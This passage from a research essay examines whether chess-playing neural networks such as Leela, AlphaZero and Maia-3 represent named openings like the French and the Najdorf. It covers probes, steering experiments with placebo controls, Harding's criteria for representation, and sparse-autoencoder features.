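Unlike a lookup table, a neural network treats similar positions similarly, but it may respond to individual features they share rather than to the opening as a whole. For example, it might play ...c5 in both the French and the Caro-Kann because Black can attack White's pawn on d4. The move would fit both openings, but the model would not have used the concept "French" to choose it.

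The Ruy Lopez results also illustrate the reverse problem. The run that plays the Berlin and the run that plays 3...a6 might represent the Ruy Lopez equally clearly, with a probe doing equally well on both, even though they choose different replies for Black. A model's preference for one reply is therefore weak evidence about whether it represents the category.

#### Asking for an opening by name

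Some newer models accept the name of an opening as an instruction. One of them, UniMaia (Siu and Istead), keeps the weights of its underlying Leela network frozen. A second branch processes the prompt and adds corrections to Leela's activations at every layer, so the prompt works much like a learned intervention.

Siu and Istead tested the model on more than 30,000 positions from human games, each with a prompt describing the opening, and counted how often its top move matched the move played in the game. Some prompts described the opening only up to the current position, while others also included the moves that normally come next.

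| Model | Partial information | With the opening's next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, no prompt | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| ALLIE, no prompt | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| UniMaia | 70.9% | 81.6% |
| ChessGPT | 80.0% | 89.6% |

UniMaia's lead over Leela overstates the effect of the prompt. Leela was trained to play well, while UniMaia was trained to imitate people, which helps on this test regardless of the prompt. ALLIE also imitates people but doesn't receive the opening's name, so it is a fairer comparison. UniMaia leads ALLIE by about 9 points when the prompt gives partial information and 20 points when it includes the next moves, though in that case UniMaia could do well by copying them.

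ChessGPT (unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT), a language model trained on chess games and text, did even better than UniMaia on openings but worse on more general instructions. This supports Siu and Istead's caution that the test may partly reward memorising the names of openings and their moves.

A cleaner test would give UniMaia the same position twice, once with the right opening name and once with the name of a rival opening. Badanin (2026) used this design with players' names on CHSM8, a 210-million-parameter model that accepts free-text requests such as "go for the Sicilian Defense". In about 20,500 games by 20 top players, naming the right player instead of another top player raised the average probability the model assigned to the player's actual moves from 47.1% to 48.7%.

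Some requests changed CHSM8's play far more. When Badanin asked it to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of games, up from 13%. The four main tests cover queen trades, pawn moves, castling and attacking play, so they don't show how reliably CHSM8 follows a request for an opening.

Even if UniMaia followed its prompts perfectly, that wouldn't show whether AlphaZero or Leela uses the concept when choosing a move. The prompt supplies the category, and UniMaia's added branch can learn which moves go with "Najdorf" even if the frozen Leela network underneath never grouped Najdorf positions together.

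### An experiment for the French

To find out whether Leela uses the French as a category, a researcher could take positions from a similar opening, push their activations toward the French, and see whether the moves become more French. The Caro-Kann is a suitable near miss. The two positions below arise after the same number of plies, with Black to move, and differ only in Black's c- and e-pawns:

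- **French:** after 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.e5, Black's main move is 3...c5.
- **Caro-Kann:** after 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5 3.e5, Black's main move is 3...Bf5, but 3...c5 is also a reasonable choice.

The prediction is that pushing the model's activations on Caro-Kann positions toward the French will make ...c5 more likely. Before running the experiment, the researcher should write down this prediction, which layers to change, how large the push will be, and how much more likely ...c5 must become to count as a success.

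The French direction could be a mean difference between French positions and positions from other openings at the same ply, with the same side to move. The researcher should leave the 3.e5 lines of both openings out of this calculation, because otherwise the direction might capture little more than the difference between these two boards.

It could still mainly encode "Black has a pawn on e6". Such a push would make ...Bf5 less likely, because a pawn on e6 would block the bishop, and the lost probability would have to go to other moves, including ...c5. The placebo should therefore be a direction for a black pawn on e6, fitted on openings other than the French, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined. The researcher would scale it to the same length and compare the share of ...c5 among all moves except ...Bf5. With invented numbers, a positive result might look like this:

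| Push | ...Bf5 | ...c5 | All other moves | Share of ...c5 without ...Bf5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Pawn on e6 (placebo) | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| French | 40% | 45% | 15% | 75% |

Both pushes make ...c5 more likely, but the placebo push does so only by making ...Bf5 less likely. The French push also makes ...c5 more likely relative to the remaining moves.

Black's c-pawn provides another test of what the intervention changes. It moves from c7 to c5 in the French but from c6 to c5 in the Caro-Kann, and Leela's output lists these as separate moves. If the intervention only makes Leela represent the pawns as in the French, some probability may go to the move from c7, which is illegal here because c7 is empty. If it adds the plan of attacking White's centre, the legal move from c6 should become more likely. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to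 examine Leela's output before the program discards illegal moves.

The usual Leela network would also receive conflicting information, because its input includes up to seven earlier positions, which at this point in the game show every move of the Caro-Kann. A version of Leela that receives only the current position would avoid this problem.

One pair of positions is too few, so the experiment should include many Caro-Kann positions in which ...c5 is still possible. It should also include the reverse test, removing the French direction from French positions. This should make ...c5 less likely, and by more than removing the placebo does. If the French and placebo directions have the same effect, Leela is probably responding to the pawn on e6. If neither has any effect at any layer, the French direction doesn't influence Leela's choice of ...c5, even if a probe can name the opening accurately.

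## When does recognising an opening count as representing it?

Researchers set very different standards for what counts as representing an opening. The loosest requires only that a probe can predict the opening's label from the model's activations. Stricter ones also require that the model uses the information, or that it could get the opening wrong. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Leela represents the Najdorf.

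### Standards in the chess studies

McGrath and colleagues count any function that assigns a number to the network's input as a concept. "Najdorf position" qualifies, and so does "one of these 37 positions". The definition excludes little beyond names that depend on moves AlphaZero's input no longer contains. They claim only that a probe shows a correlation between the concept and the activations, and that it does not provide evidence about causes. A well-controlled probe for Najdorf positions would meet this standard.

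Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. Their example is a beak, since anyone who learns what a beak is can use it to identify birds. They test whether a concept is useful by teaching it to another agent and checking whether the agent improves.

The researchers first tried teaching the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero. For the concepts they had discovered, they chose the latest version whose top move matched the fully trained network's less than 20% of the time. They trained this version to imitate the fully trained network on some of a concept's positions, then tested it on the others. It improved much more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage of the selection eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

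Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If the tests were that size, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, and the group went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. All four players studied the concept puzzles, so we can't tell how much they would have gained from studying other AlphaZero positions.

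Schut and colleagues report the student test for their discovered concepts but not for openings. A researcher could train a student on AlphaZero's moves in some Najdorf positions and test it on others. This student would probably beat one trained on random positions, since training on almost any group of similar positions should help with others in that group. A better comparison is a student trained on other Open Sicilians. If that student does equally well, the useful category is probably the Open Sicilian rather than the narrower Najdorf. Even if the Najdorf student did clearly better, the test would not show whether AlphaZero itself groups these positions together, because the student learns only from AlphaZero's moves.

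Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues expect a model that understands a concept to recognise it in unfamiliar settings, so they interpret the lower probe accuracy in Chess960 as a sign of memorisation. A researcher could apply the same standard to the Najdorf by testing positions with very unusual sixth moves.

### Harding's three conditions

The most detailed standard comes from philosophy. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests for language models. These tests apply just as well to a chess network.

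Suppose a system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Let h(s) be the activations at some layer for one input s, and h(D) the pattern of activations across all the inputs. Harding suggests that h(D) represents a property Z if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** h(D) bears information about Z.
- **Use:** S uses the information that h(D) bears about Z to perform D.
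- **Misrepresentation:** For an input s in D, h(s) could in principle misrepresent Z.

Harding calls these the building blocks of a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, but suggests experimenters can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice. In the Najdorf case, S could be Leela, D the task of choosing good moves, and Z whether the position is a Najdorf.

A probe with a low error on unseen inputs is enough to meet the first condition.

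The second condition requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the Najdorf less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding measures a probe's uncertainty by its entropy, which for a yes-or-no label with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If the intervention lowers the probe's probability for "Najdorf" from 95% to 60%, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. Lowering the probability to 5% would leave the entropy at 0.29 bits, because the probe would then assign 95% to "not Najdorf".

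Removing a distinction that the model uses should make its output worse in an expected way. For example, White can meet the Scheveningen (5...e6) with 6.g4, the Keres Attack. The same move loses a pawn against the Najdorf, where Black's e-pawn is still on e7 and the bishop on c8 helps attack g4. If Leela uses the distinction between these openings, removing it should make 6.g4 more likely in a Najdorf. If Leela starts giving away its queen instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

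A researcher would test for misrepresentation by examining Leela's mistakes. Suppose Leela plays 6.g4 against the Najdorf without any intervention. Its activations may be misrepresenting the position as a Scheveningen. If so, changing them until the probes correctly indicate a Najdorf should make 6.g4 less likely. This test separates the model's errors from the probe's. When a probe classifies a Ruy Lopez as a Najdorf, the probe itself may be wrong, and there is no reason to attribute the error to Leela unless correcting the activations improves its play.

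Not everyone accepts the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so the criteria for identifying representations don't need to include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a language model's activations count as beliefs, finds the condition redundant for its purposes. Dropping it wouldn't help a study that only trains probes, because such a study doesn't test whether the model uses the information either.

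#### Changing the opening without moving the pieces

The requirement to leave other properties unchanged is especially hard to meet for openings. After an intervention, Leela might play 6.g4 because its activations encode Black's e-pawn on the wrong square, without using any category for the Scheveningen or the Najdorf. To rule this out, the intervention would have to weaken the "Najdorf" signal while leaving the outputs of all the piece probes unchanged.

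No real position could produce such activations, because a position with all 30 pieces on the squares they occupy after 5...a6 is a Najdorf by definition. The intervention can therefore affect Leela's moves as predicted only if Leela encodes something about the opening in addition to the pieces. That effect would be strong evidence for a separate category. If every intervention that weakens "Najdorf" also changes where the pawns appear to be, Leela may have no representation of the opening apart from the pawns.

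Harding accepts that the control can only be approximate, and suggests comparing an intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

Replacing the activations from a Najdorf position with those from a Scheveningen position wouldn't solve the problem, because the pawns would change along with the opening. Harding also objects that such swaps assume the model represents the second position correctly.

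### Three properties with the same examples

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 5,000 Najdorf positions, all with a black pawn on a6, and the negative examples include no other Open Sicilians with a pawn there. At least three descriptions fit the positive examples perfectly: "Najdorf", "one of these 5,000 positions" and "Open Sicilian with a black pawn on a6". The training data gives no reason to prefer one over another, so the researcher needs test positions on which they disagree:

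| Test position | Najdorf | One of the 5,000 | Open Sicilian with a pawn on a6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Najdorf with a very unusual sixth move | yes | no | yes |
| Classical after 5...Nc6 6.Bg5 e6 7.Qd2 a6 | no | no | yes |
| Kan after 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 a6 | no | no | yes |
| Najdorf after White sacrifices a bishop on b5 and Black replies ...axb5 | yes | no | no |

Success on the first row rules out a memorised list. The other rows test whether the probe detects the named opening or just the pawn on a6. A probe that labels the Classical and Kan positions as Najdorf, but not the Najdorf position without a pawn on a6, has evidently learned to detect the pawn.

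The researcher should keep these positions out of the training set. A probe trained on them could learn whichever distinction the labels follow, because the activations probably contain enough information about the pieces to support either. Even a clean result on the test set is mainly evidence about the probe, because a penalty on large weights favours simple solutions. The probe may rely on the a6 pawn even if the model also has a broader Najdorf category.

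Training a separate probe for each description might not settle the matter either, because the model can carry information about both. The researcher has to intervene on positions where only one description applies to find out which one affects the model's moves. Harding also mentions this approach for correlated properties.

Some rival descriptions, such as "Najdorf with at least 20 pieces", will still fit the results however many positions are tested. If the label covers only the position right after 5...a6, no test could distinguish "the Najdorf" from "these 30 pieces on these squares", because both phrases describe the same position.

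### Does the model's category have to match the human one?

One could reply that an exact match doesn't matter. Suppose Leela groups the Najdorf with the Kan and every other Open Sicilian in which Black has played ...a6. In all of them, Black can often continue with ...b5 to gain space on the queenside, and White has to decide whether to prevent this with a4. This grouping might be more useful for choosing a move than the human one, which depends on the order in which players happened to discover and name these lines. It could qualify as a concept under Schut and colleagues' definition.

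"Najdorf" would then be a misleading name for the category. A reader who learns that Leela has a Najdorf concept will wrongly expect it to distinguish the Najdorf from the Kan, and to keep recognising a Najdorf after ...axb5. If a sample contained 1,000 Najdorfs and 600 Kans, and the category covered all of them, 37.5% of the positions it included would be Kans. The same category could get a perfect score on a dataset without any Kans.

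These arguments are compatible, because the first is about which category the model has and the second is about what to call it. The researcher should describe the category as precisely as the tests allow, for example as "Open Sicilian with ...a6", and use the opening's name only if the model also passes the tests that distinguish the opening from that category.

### Features found without labels

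Probes start from human labels, so they can't show which categories a model would form by itself. Feature-discovery methods, such as sparse autoencoders, find features first, and people then try to work out what each one responds to. If a feature found this way were active in Najdorf positions and inactive in near misses, the labels could not have created it.

In an early attempt, McGrath and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which expresses each layer's activations as combinations of a small number of factors, and found some factors related to AlphaZero's choice of move. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to recover board properties such as piece locations. Two studies from 2026 went much further.

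#### Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed all 15 layers of a Leela network. For each layer, they trained one set of sparse features to reproduce the attention step, which moves information between squares, and another to reproduce the step that processes each square separately. The sets contain 491,520 features in total, 16,384 in each, and about 30 per set are active on any one square.

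Lin and colleagues interpreted features by looking at the squares where they were most active. For 21 of them, they also wrote a rule and measured the feature's precision and its recall, which is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. The table gives five examples:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The square contains an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| The player's knight can reach the square | 100% | 61.3% |
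| The player's pawn can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The player's queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Low recall often means that the feature is narrower than the rule, for example when several features each cover some of the checks that win a rook. Lin and colleagues also asked three chess players to rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the activations looked. The features for individual squares averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons.

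One experiment by Lin and colleagues comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. In the position they used, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't defend the pawn because a black knight on g7 is in the way. A feature for squares that the opponent's rook defends along a rank is active on g7 but not on h7. The feature has 99.3% precision, which is good evidence that it carries this information. When they copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The model therefore responds to the feature, and a false value leads to the expected kind of mistake. Harding's control would also require the copying to leave unrelated information intact.

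The same position shows a difficulty in applying the condition for use. Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 90.6%. The information clearly affected the move, but removing it made the output better instead of worse. Harding recommends testing for use on inputs where the model originally succeeds, and Leela had not succeeded here, since its first choice was a different move.

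None of the 21 features tracks an opening. They cover things like piece locations, captures, threats and the expected result of the game.

#### Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues applied a similar method to two of the eight layers in an earlier version of Maia-3. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, out of 8,192. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, this is an approximately unbiased sample. Many of the features respond to familiar patterns, such as a knight pinned by a bishop or a king at risk of mate on the back rank. They marked six as not interpretable.

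One annotation does name an opening, describing a queenside square from which the player's knight can become active "in Queen's gambit structures". The feature it describes is for a useful square in a certain kind of position, rather than for the Queen's Gambit itself. The annotation is based on the squares where the feature was most active, and Monroe and colleagues report no precision or recall for it.

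A simple test would compare two rules, one based on whether the Lichess list names a position as a Queen's Gambit and the other on the pawn structure. The Caro-Kann Exchange Variation would help separate them, because it produces the same pawn structure as the Queen's Gambit Declined Exchange Variation, with the colours reversed.

#### Why the missing features prove little

None of these studies reports a feature that tracks a named opening, but they examined very few features. Even if 20 of Maia-3's 8,192 features tracked openings, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 91% of the time, since (1 − 20/8192)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91. The 21 Leela features are an even smaller share of the total, and they aren't a random sample.

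The methods might also split an opening across several features. Leela could have separate features for the Najdorf with 6.Be3 and the Najdorf with 6.Bg5, or represent the opening by a combination of features that are also active elsewhere. Most of the annotated features respond to particular squares, whereas an opening is a property of the whole board. A single feature could still represent an opening, since Lin and colleagues found features that are active on every square when Leela predicts a win or a loss.

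The concepts that Schut and colleagues discovered in AlphaZero are also poor evidence that the network lacks familiar human concepts. Their search used positions where two late versions of the network preferred different moves. It also discarded concepts that activations from human games could explain as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could. That filter would probably have removed a familiar human category like the Najdorf.

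A researcher could easily search Lin and colleagues' features directly by labelling a large set of positions, measuring every feature's precision and recall for the Najdorf, and selecting the best ones. Some of the 491,520 features will match by luck. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by accident, about 49 would pass. The researcher should therefore test the selected features again on new games, and include Kan and Classical positions with a black pawn on a6. The positions would still reflect human choices, because Lin and colleagues trained their features on Lichess games, where the Najdorf appears as often as people choose to play it. Training a second set of features on Leela's self-play games would show whether the same categories emerge without human games.
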